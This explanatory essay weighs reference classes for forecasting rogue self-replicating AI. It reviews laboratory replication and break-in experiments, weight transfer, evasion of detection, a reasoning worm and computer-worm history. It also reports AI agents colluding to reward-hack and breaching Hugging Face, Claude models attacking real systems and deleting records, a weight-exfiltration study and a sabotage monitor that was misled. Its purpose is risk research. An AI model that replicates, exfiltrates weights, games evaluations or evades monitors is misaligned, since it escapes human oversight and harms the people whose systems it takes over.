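# Choosing a Reference Class for Rogue Replicating AI: Malware, Pathogens, Invasive Species or Criminal Organizations

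## What is rogue replicating AI, and what does a reference class do?

A rogue replicating AI is an AI system outside any person's control that starts new copies of itself or recruits other AI systems. No such system has a track record in the wild, so nobody can measure how often one spreads, how long it lasts or what damage it does. People estimating the danger therefore compare it with things that do have a record, and four comparisons are common. Computer worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer without their author breaking into each one, run on the same machines and networks a rogue AI would use. Infectious diseases spread as a rogue AI might, with each case producing more cases. Invasive species arrive where nothing has adapted to them, and either die out or settle. Criminal organizations earn money, hide, and plan around the police.

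A forecaster who compares rogue replicating AI to malware, pathogens, invasive species or criminal organizations bases a starting estimate on the history of outbreaks, failures and countermeasures in that class. The estimate's accuracy depends on what the AI system has in common with the class, which depends in turn on what the system copies when it replicates.

An AI agent has two main parts, a model and its scaffolding. The model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. The scaffolding is an ordinary program that gives the model its task, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. It usually comes with some text files that hold instructions and memory. The two parts are often on different computers and can spread separately, so replication takes more than one form.

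### Three ways to make a copy

The most literal form is a model that copies its own weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Fudan University that count a system as self-replicating only if it creates, without human help, a running, separate copy of itself with the same functions on a device it can reach. The system has to get past the device's login, transfer its code and weights, install the model as a service that answers queries, and start the agent program that sends those queries. The copy is separate if it keeps running when the original stops, and having the same functions includes being able to repeat these four steps.

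The transfer step can be slow. A model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte. Sending it over a slow home connection that uploads ten megabits a second would take nine days. A 14-billion-parameter model, a size that Pan and colleagues note can run on a personal computer, would take about six hours over the same connection.

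An agent may have no access to its own weights because the company that owns the model keeps them on guarded servers. It can still rent or hijack a machine and install an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as replication. Pan and colleagues exclude it, arguing that a freshly installed model cannot replicate further. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of how populations of AI agents grow, includes it. The paper counts a system as a member of the population if it is active and can contribute to later attempts to add members, regardless of its ancestry. Copying weights, seizing a computer, or restarting a system on a new computer does not by itself add a member. A controlling agent and the helpers it directs count as one member if they act as one system.

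The two definitions are closer than they look. A downloaded model that only waits for questions meets neither. The same model, given scaffolding and an instruction to keep spreading, can do what Pan and colleagues say a bare model cannot. The wider definition is better for estimating danger, since a hospital with hijacked servers is no better off if the intruder's weights came from a different company than the first intruder's. A copy here therefore means one running AI system that can help set up more.

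The lightest form is an agent that spreads only its instructions and memory and calls a commercial model over the internet to do its thinking. For example, an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, would have to copy only the text files that distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. These total about 50 kilobytes, and anybody can download the rest. An agent of this kind could set itself up on a cheap or free server in minutes. It would then need access to a model, through an account it pays for or through stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a company's model and bill the owner of the key.

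That dependence is a serious weakness, and it is why Pan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models. If the agent relies on a model that only OpenAI hosts, OpenAI can stop both the original and the replica by shutting down the server. The company would first have to notice the agent and pick out its requests from an enormous volume of ordinary traffic. The agent might also move to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on a machine it controls. In that last case, this form overlaps with the previous one, and the company can no longer shut the agent down.

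Crawley and Tanaka add another route, in which a rogue AI recruits AI systems that are already running instead of installing new ones. Recruitment belongs in the definition because a recruited system can do the same work as a new one.

### Who starts the copying

An AI system may replicate because a person tells it to or without being told, and experiments on the two cases measure different things. Pan and colleagues assigned replication as a task to test whether a system could do it. In a separate scenario, they gave the system an unrelated task and let it come across signs that people meant to shut it down, to test whether it would copy itself unprompted. A forecast needs both figures, as well as the number of people who would deliberately tell a system to replicate, which no laboratory can measure.

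A replicating AI becomes rogue once nobody can call it back, whichever way it began. That can happen through malice, carelessness or an ordinary instruction that the system carried further than its author expected. If the person who launched the system still directs it and can stop it, it is a tool, no matter how harmful it is.

News coverage tends to confuse replication with breaking out of a test environment or breaking into someone else's system. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes these breakouts and break-ins from full escape and insider infiltration, and says that the first two have happened while the other two remain hypothetical. Its running example is an attack in summer 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, in this attack, OpenAI's models got out of internal testing and hacked the AI-sharing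 platform Hugging Face.

A system can do both of those things without copying its weights, because developers usually divide the work among several servers. A commenter on *but have the weights left the server*, a 2026 post pressing OpenAI to prove that no copy had got away, describes the usual division: an inference server holds the weights and runs the model, a scaffold server keeps the agent going, and an execution server runs the code the agent writes. A model that breaks out of its test environment has escaped the execution server. To take its weights along, it would also have to get into the inference server, which companies guard more closely because a rival could profit from the weights. *But have the weights left the server* argues that this makes a hidden copy unlikely but still possible, and that the developer should have to show there is none.

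### Base rates and the outside view

Suppose a family wants to add a room to their house. The builder correctly lists the materials and days of labor and quotes $50,000. The family then learns that twenty households in the town built similar extensions, which cost on average 30 percent more than the builder had quoted. The more sensible budget is $65,000, even though nobody can yet say which problems, such as a burst pipe or a late window delivery, will account for the extra $15,000.

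The twenty extensions are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to predict it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class. If fifteen of the twenty went over budget, the base rate of going over is 75 percent. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call predicting from the class the "outside view" and contrast it with the "inside view". The builder's itemized list is an inside view because it works forward from the details of one project, and it tends to leave out whatever the builder did not think of.

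For a rogue AI, the inside view would be a step-by-step account of how a particular model acquires servers, pays for them and avoids detection. Such accounts are useful, but every step is a guess about something that has not happened, and a forecaster can justify a high or low estimate by adding or dropping a step. The outside view starts from what happened with computer worms, invasive species or criminal gangs. Forecasters disagree about how much weight it deserves for a technology without precedent.

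A base rate also needs a full count of the cases, including those that had little effect. A list of famous worms leaves out the ones that died out quickly, so the share of worms on it that caused disasters will be higher than the share among all worms.

### One case, many classes

The family runs into trouble when they ask further questions. Their builder's past jobs ran only 5 percent over, which points to $52,500. Houses on their street stand on clay, and extensions on clay ran 60 percent over, which points to $80,000. All three figures correctly summarize real cases, and the planned extension belongs to all three classes.

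Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach observed that a single event belongs to many reference classes and has a different probability in each. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That helps when there is plenty of data, but the family would want to look at extensions by this builder on clay, and there may have been only one. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case, but eventually leaves too few of them for a meaningful average.

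In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects any account of probability informative enough to guide action, not just Reichenbach's view of probability as a frequency. He proposed treating probability as conditional from the start. On this view, there is a probability of an overrun given this builder and another given clay soil, but no further fact about *the* probability of an overrun. The family no longer has to work out which number is the true one, but they still have to choose a budget.

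Choosing a reference class for rogue replicating AI is hard because the narrowest class that fits it is empty. Nobody has records of self-spreading software that also reasons, earns money and recruits. The broader classes that do have members share only some of these features, and nothing about rogue AI itself determines which one to use. A forecaster can therefore say only what would follow if it behaved like a worm, or like an invasive species.

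Some choices are still better than others. The family would learn more from extensions to houses on clay soil than from extensions to houses with green front doors, because clay soil affects the cost of foundations and door color doesn't. A class is informative to the extent that its members share the features that cause the outcome. Choosing a class for a spreading AI therefore means naming those features and checking each comparison against them.

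### Four tests

A growing population gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka write this down first for copies that work alone. Let *q* be the probability that one copy's attempt to add more succeeds, *κ* the average number of copies that a success adds, and *μ* the loss rate, the share of copies shut down, detected or starved of resources in the time an attempt takes. The population grows, on average, when

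*κq* > *μ*.

Suppose each copy makes one attempt to spread per period, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success adds three copies. If a fifth of the copies are lost to defenders and empty accounts in the same period, every hundred copies gain thirty and lose twenty. If the loss rate doubles, they lose forty and the population shrinks. Four features of anything that spreads affect these quantities or how they change over time, and they serve as the tests for every comparison.

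The test of adaptation is whether the approach changes after something blocks a copy, such as a cloud company closing the account it runs on. The change may come from chance, because copies vary slightly and only those that happened to avoid the block are still running. It may also come from reasoning, if a copy worked out why the account was closed and tried something else. Chance needs many copies and many failures, while reasoning may need only one failure. An AI agent could change in both ways, since rewriting its own instruction files produces variants whether or not the rewrites are clever.

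A copy's resource needs are what it must obtain to keep running for another week, and they differ sharply among the forms of replication. A copy with large weights of its own needs expensive specialized hardware, which somebody owns and somebody pays to power. An agent that calls a commercial model can run on a very modest server but needs a working account every day. Whichever of these resources is scarce limits how many copies there can be and gives defenders a place to look.

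The comparisons differ most on intent, meaning whether anything pursues a goal that the spreading serves. The goal may belong to the thing that spreads or to a person behind it, or there may be no goal at all. Whether or not an AI system has wishes or experiences, it counts as having intent if it keeps the same goal while changing how it pursues it, for instance by pausing for a month when spreading would attract attention. A population that can do this will not have a steady *q* and *μ*, so a loss rate measured in a quiet month may be a poor predictor of the next month's.

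The last test, defender response, covers what has stopped members of the reference class in the past, who stopped them, and how long it took. A measure that ended past outbreaks supports a comparison only if somebody could use it against an AI system. A company that hosts a model can cut off an agent that depends on it, much as a bank can freeze an account, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it.

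## What have AI systems done so far that a comparison must explain?

A comparison must explain both laboratory experiments and incidents outside the laboratory. In the experiments, AI systems replicated when prompted to, on machines that researchers had prepared. Outside the laboratory, AI agents broke into several organizations' computers without permission in 2026, but nobody has reported that they left running copies of themselves behind.

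### Component tests and prepared machines

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, started by testing the separate abilities that replication requires. Its RepliBench benchmark, released in 2025, covers four: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights off the server that holds them, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families.

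That standard is low for a single agent, since a model that succeeds on 7 percent of its tries meets it. It suits a population better, because many copies can each try and one success adds a member. Air and colleagues also cite a rapid rise in scores in the institute's measurements, from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

UK AISI tested seven models and found that they were good at obtaining computing power but weak at installing themselves on it and staying there. It also warns that a model able to do each part may still fail to complete the whole process. For example, if a model had an independent 60 percent chance of passing each of the four stages, it would pass all four about 13 percent of the time.

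The Fudan University experiments tested the whole task. Of 32 AI systems, 11 replicated themselves, and the smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters. Systems with more capable models did better. One built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 70 percent of trials, according to Air and colleagues.

The Fudan team gave the systems direct access to the machine they were to copy themselves onto, so the systems didn't have to break into it or pay for it. They mostly had to write code and run commands, which language models do well. The experiments therefore show that a fairly small model can install itself, but they give no estimate of how often a copy would succeed if it had to find and seize its own machine.

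### Breaking in and then copying

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested whether AI agents could also break into the servers they copied a model to. They built web servers that each had one deliberate security flaw. In a single prompt, they instructed an AI agent to get into a server and install a complete model there, along with its scaffolding. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered queries.

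Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6 percent). Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeded in 16 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 percent). OpenAI's models went from no successes in 47 runs with GPT-5 to a 33 percent success rate with GPT-5.4 about seven months later.

The rise from 6 to 81 percent came entirely from better performance after the break-in, in moving and installing the model. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and got the model answering in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, transferred the weights in all 35 and got the model answering in 29. The planted flaw was too easy to exploit for these runs to show whether Opus 4.6 is better at breaking in.

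The Claude and GPT models also did not copy themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. Instead, they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. This is replication only in the wider sense, and the installed model is worse at spreading than the model that installed it. When Qwen3.5-122B tried to copy itself, it succeeded in 19 percent of runs. If a hundred Opus 4.6 agents made one attempt each, they would produce 81 Qwen copies, and one attempt by each of those copies would produce about 15 more.

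The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs. This 33 percent rate matched GPT-5.4's and was higher than the larger Qwen model's, though the two Qwen models differed in scaffolding as well as size.

All these percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, and counting those runs as failures cuts its success rate from 33 to 15 percent. For Qwen3.5-122B, the rate falls from 19 to 7 percent. The right figure for a forecast depends on who starts the copying. Somebody who wants to launch a worm can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, so the higher figure applies. For a system that might start spreading unprompted, a refusal is some evidence that it wouldn't.

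A population needs copies that make further copies. In one of two tests of this, Air and colleagues saved the state of servers on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then restarted from there against new servers with different flaws. The second-generation attempts succeeded 9 percent of the time and the third-generation attempts 6 percent. If each copy made only one attempt, the chance of three successes in a row would be about one in a thousand, but copies in the wild could try more than once.

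In the second test, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped the test. A single run shows that such a chain is possible but is not enough to estimate a rate.

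In both tests, each copy already had the address of a vulnerable machine with enough hardware. Palisade's figures therefore estimate *q*, the chance that an attempt to spread succeeds, only for a copy that has found a suitable target. Air and colleagues did not test whether copies could find such targets, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck in the wild.

### A worm that reasons

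In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto presented a worm run by an open-weight language model. A conventional worm, such as WannaCry in 2017, carries a fixed exploit, which is code that uses a particular software flaw to take control of a system. Fixing that flaw stops the worm. The Toronto worm instead examines each machine it reaches and devises an attack for it, so fixing any one flaw does not stop it everywhere.

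The test network had 33 machines, a mix of Linux and Windows computers and internet-connected devices, with flaws common in corporate networks. The worm took about five days to infect half of the machines. If it started from one machine, the number infected doubled roughly four times, or about once every 30 hours.

According to CleverHans, the Toronto group's website, each infected machine provides either computing power or reach. A server with a graphics processor can run the model, while a thermostat cannot but may connect to machines the worm couldn't otherwise contact. In the main trials, the agents appear to have shared a pool of graphics processors, and the group separately tested moving the model itself onto captured machines. The five-day figure is therefore better evidence about how agents spread through a network than about how model weights do. A count of infected machines can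 also overstate the number of copies, since some machines only relay traffic.

The worm still replicates in the sense that matters for danger, because its agents keep setting up more agents without a person directing each step. However, a person launched it on a closed network and could end the experiment.

### Small models on household devices

The Palisade and Toronto experiments both relied on graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a worm could work without a graphics processor. They looked at small models on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

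The first problem is fitting a useful model onto a household device. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, so each ran a piece of it. Together they produced answers, but slowly. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which matters because household devices vary so much.

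In a separate experiment on spreading, researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

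The warning is about models smaller than GLM-5.2. It assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate, in which case they would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and small replicators might become possible soon after. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to be slow, with a doubling time of days. But if the number of infected devices doubled every three days and nobody cleaned any, one device would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. To shrink the population, defenders would have to clean more than a fifth of the infected devices every day, but the owner of a TV box has little reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

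Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had "engineered" the experiment "to succeed". According to Nolan, he pointed out that their own testing software launched the programs, that the prompt told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the evaluations simplified. The missing login is the most serious objection for estimating *q*. The instruction to spread matters less, because the experiment tested ability and people who want to spread malware will give that instruction.

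### What a copy needs to run

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the hardware that runs it. Developers can shrink them by storing each number less precisely, a method called quantization. At one byte per parameter, a billion parameters take up a gigabyte. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes in Palisade's experiments, close to the 122 gigabytes this rule gives.

Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters running on one standard server with eight graphics processors. Nolan writes that some frontier models, the most capable at a given time, may have more than five trillion parameters. Just storing five trillion parameters at one byte each would take 63 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece.

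| Model | Parameters | Hardware that ran it | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (one version) | 26 billion | 15 Android TV boxes | $825 to buy | Nolan |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | One A100 data-center processor | $1–2 an hour to rent | Air and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | Two H100 data-center processors | $5–8 an hour to rent | Air and colleagues |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1 trillion | One server with eight processors | Not given | Gizchina |

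Renting hardware for a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would cost roughly $170 to $340 a week, and for a copy of Qwen3.5-122B about $840 to $1,340. A business could easily afford this, but an agent with no bank account would have trouble paying. A worm that runs on hijacked machines avoids the cost, but has to find machines that are both powerful enough and badly defended. Air and colleagues note that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable processors. The two smaller Qwen models they tested would also fit on a high-end consumer graphics card, which would add many home computers to the possible hosts.

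A rogue frontier model would have to steal its guarded weights and then run on a lot of expensive hardware without the hardware's owner noticing. In the near future, small open-weight models are therefore the AI systems most likely to form a large population, and a forecaster should not assume that every copy is as capable as a frontier model.

### Objections to the Palisade study

One of the two main objections security experts raised to Palisade's experiments is that the targets were poorly defended. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their servers had no firewall or intrusion detection and stored login details where real web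 applications rarely keep them.

The other objection is that AI models are far larger than conventional worms, which are small files. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One added that a system as powerful as Mythos, Anthropic's frontier model, could not feasibly replicate because of the resources it needs.

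The objection about size is much weaker for small models. A model with 9 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about the size of a film. Sending it over the slow home connection from the earlier example would take an hour, compared with more than a day for Qwen3.5-122B. Few people monitor their home network. A copy can also download the weights from a public site instead of from the previous victim, and in some of Palisade's runs, agents did this without any suggestion from the researchers.

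They do less to answer the objection about planted flaws. Anthropic's test had even easier targets than Palisade's. But easy targets represent cheap household gadgets more fairly than they represent a company's servers, because many of those gadgets are insecure.

The two answers are also hard to combine. In October 2026, the models that fit on TV boxes could not complete the spread from one box to another, and the open-weight model that did was larger. Qwen3.6-27B, which is about the size of the model on the 15 boxes, replicated in Palisade's experiment, but onto servers with data-center processors. Until a single small model can both run on such boxes and complete the spread between them, the experts are right that the published experiments do not amount to a working threat in the wild, but their argument from file size will weaken as small models improve.

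### Break-ins without replication

The incidents of 2026 involved real victims, and no researcher had asked the agents to attack them. The largest began with AI agents cheating on tests. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately collaborated on reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the testers did not intend). They used a shared server for storing software as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

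OpenAI published its own account and brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, for an independent review. According to Business Standard (2026), the findings show that agents shared discoveries, divided up work and pursued objectives beyond their assignments.

The agents in this incident coordinated and broke into systems, but the published findings do not establish that any of them copied its weights or set up a new instance on a victim's machine. Their behavior did come close to recruitment, since agents that started with separate assignments ended up working on a common attack. Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident in their population model. But the agents came from OpenAI's own test runs, and the company could shut them down. A rogue population would also have to keep the systems it recruited out of their owner's reach.

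Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own after searching its records. The search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests in which the prompt told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Across seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models attacked real systems.

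In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted records there.

None of Anthropic's incidents involved replication. Each run had a single instance of Claude, and the company found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The package reached 15 systems, but it was ordinary malware, and Claude did not run on the machines that installed it.

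ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes an August 2026 test in which researchers told agents to translate one piece of software into different programming languages, without telling them about each other. When the agents noticed the conflicting changes, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to attack their rivals, but they did not copy themselves.

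### Adaptation, resources, intent and defenders

Adaptation has the strongest evidence. In the Toronto experiment, according to the researchers quoted in *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), different replicas of the worm retried machines that had resisted the first attempts, and each reasoned afresh until one succeeded. The worm thus adapted through both reasoning and chance. Anthropic found something closer to inheritance. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, even though the weights stayed the same.

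In these experiments, however, the obstacles mostly did not change. The agents adapted to unfamiliar machines and failed commands, but they might fare differently against a security team that studies them and changes its defenses. That is hard to test in a laboratory.

The experiments provide much better evidence that AI systems can steal resources than that they can earn them. The Toronto worm ran on hardware it captured, so each new infection cost its operator nothing. Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy one, and when that failed, it found a free email service that did not require a phone number. The improvisation was impressive, but the system could not make a small payment. None of these experiments shows a population of copies supporting itself on legitimate income for months.

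The replication experiments did not test whether models would try to replicate on their own, because the prompts supplied the goal. Air and colleagues summarize a few other studies that did. In one, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. However, UK AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Models therefore seem to replicate unprompted in certain contrived situations and rarely, if ever, outside them.

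Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, yet Mythos 5 kept working on that task through attacks on real companies. That counts as intent even though the goal came from a prompt. But there is no evidence that a goal of spreading survives over many generations of copies. Palisade's longest chain had three, and each copy received the original prompt again.

Defender response is the least tested of the four. Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication took with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. The comparison is alarming but somewhat unfair, because many intruders work quietly, while a server that suddenly receives 119 gigabytes and starts running its graphics processors at full power is conspicuous. Nobody was monitoring Palisade's targets, so the experiment cannot show how much sooner than ten days a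 company would detect such activity.

The real incidents offer some discouraging evidence about detection. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August at the earliest. Both companies ran the models on their own systems and kept records of what the agents did. A defender facing copies on strangers' machines would not have such records, and even good records can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried out a new one that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and it missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true.

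## How well does self-spreading malware fit?

Self-spreading malware is the most literal of the four comparisons. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the AI policy institute GovAI, lists 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017, using data collected by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. To be listed, a worm had to have hit a significant number of companies and caused more than $800 million in damage according to at least one public source. Because the list leaves out smaller worms, it can show how often major worms appeared but not what share of new worms became major.

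### Outbreaks from 1988 to 2017

The first worm to disrupt the internet is too early for the list. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it in November 1988. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, the worm disrupted most of the country's major research centers but did no permanent damage. GAO traced its spread to two flaws in common system software and to lax handling of passwords. The disruption came from a badly chosen rule that made the worm install another copy one time in seven even when a computer already had one. The copies piled up until the machine could do little else.

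Most of the worms on the list that appeared before 2005 traveled by email. ILOVEYOU, from 2000, usually came from somebody the recipient knew. GAO's *Information Security* explains that it ran only if the recipient opened the attachment, and then mailed itself to everyone in the address book. It infected about 50 million computers in ten days and corrupted documents on them.

The Slammer worm spread in January 2003 without anyone having to open anything. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software, though an update that fixed the flaw had been available for six months. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled the network.

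Conficker appeared in November 2008 and also spread without users having to click on anything. By December it had infected millions of machines, according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*.

In 2016, Mirai infected home routers, cameras and other devices that still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) describes how infected devices searched for others and reported the passwords that worked to a central server, which then installed the malware. Mirai's operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic. Three young men pleaded guilty in 2017, but one had already published the code, and other people built new versions from it. Mirai is the closest precedent for an AI worm on household devices because it shows how many of them a very simple attack can take over.

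WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. WannaCry, which North Korean hackers wrote, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Before encrypting anything, it tried a gibberish web address and stopped if the address led to a live page. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, which ended most of the damage. Nobody is sure why the hackers included this kill switch.

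NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine. The attackers hijacked an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm then spread inside each firm's network but not from one network to another. It reached other countries because companies such as the shipping firm Maersk had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their company networks.

| Worm | Machines infected | Speed | Damage | What stopped it | Source |
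|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Up to 6,000 | Thousands within hours | Lost computing and staff time | Experts removed it from most sites within two days | GAO |
| Slammer (2003) | At least 75,000 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Overloaded networks | Lack of targets and bandwidth, then filtering and patches | Moore and colleagues |
| Conficker (2008) | About 10 million | Millions within weeks | No major attack | Nothing stopped it completely | Halstead and Righetti |
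| Mirai (2016) | About 600,000 at its peak | 65,000 in the first 20 hours | Outages at major websites | Arrests, though copies of the code survived | Antonakakis and colleagues |
| WannaCry (2017) | About 230,000 | Doubled every 1.2 hours | $1–4 billion | Its own kill switch | Halstead and Righetti |
| NotPetya (2017) | About 670,000 | Hours | About $10 billion | No route between separate networks | Halstead and Righetti |

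### What the damage figures can support

The NotPetya figure has the best evidence, though it is modest. Halstead and Righetti found one academic study that showed its method. The study added $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms to $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the businesses that depended on them, for a total of about $12 billion in 2026 dollars. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about his country's losses gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti's best guess for WannaCry is about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in it.

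Damage estimates for earlier worms are much less reliable. At one congressional hearing in 2003, figures for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and the figure in Johansmeyer's data is $65 billion. Many of the early estimates came from mi2g, a security company that never published its method. By its figures, damage from major cyberattacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, compared with 1.6-fold in a survey of US organizations. A forecaster can therefore use the list to count worms, but not to estimate their average cost.

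Even an accurate estimate of WannaCry's cost would partly reflect luck. If the worm had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for eight more hours, it would have reached 24 million machines and, at the same cost per machine, caused about $210 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti consider this too high, because a worm slows as it runs out of targets, defenders disconnect machines, and a company that has already stopped work loses little when the rest of its computers fail. They also cite the insurance market Lloyd's, which in 2019 modeled a worm that infected about 30 million to 70 million computers and put the cost at $85 billion to $193 billion.

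By one estimate, the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done around $100 billion of damage in 2017, and a rough upper bound for a worm today is $150 billion. The plausible worst case is about ten times the largest loss on record. Averaging the actual losses from the two worms would miss this worst case, even though both came close to doing far more damage.

### Why worms by individuals became rare

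Thirteen of the 17 worms on the list appeared from 1999 through 2004, and individuals probably wrote at least eight of them. The four since then came from two criminal groups and the governments of North Korea and Russia.

The main reason, according to Halstead and Righetti, is that security improved, partly because the worms had embarrassed Microsoft and its customers. In 2003 the company began releasing patches on a regular schedule and introduced an email filter, which by 2004 caught more than 90 percent of spam. A change to the update settings in Windows XP raised the share of users with current software from 5 to 90 percent. ILOVEYOU took an estimated two weeks of one person's time to create. Across a wider sample of malware, the average rose from about one month of a person's time in 2000 to ten months in 2018.

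Because major worms have become less frequent, the base rate depends heavily on the starting date. The list includes 17 major worms from 1999 to 2023, or roughly two every three years. Halstead and Righetti count two worms that did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, and estimate the chance of another at about 13 percent a year. Starting in 1999 rather than 2009 therefore makes the predicted rate of major worms about five times as high.

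The recent rate is the better guide to another worm written without AI. The choice is harder if AI does the skilled work. The individuals who launched worms before 2005 did not need much skill, and there is little reason to think such people have disappeared. If AI makes them capable again, the period from 1999 through 2004, which had about two major worms a year, becomes relevant. But these people would still face the filters and automatic updates that ended that period, so the old rate is a reason to worry about how many would try, though it is a poor estimate of how many would succeed.

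Neither rate covers an AI system that starts to spread without anybody telling it to. People launched every worm on the list.

### The exploit bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that individuals today mainly lack what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit lets an attacker run code on a remote computer with at least an administrator's powers and without any action by the user, and it works on software that more than 10 million systems use. With one, a worm can spread from machine to machine unaided and do serious damage on each.

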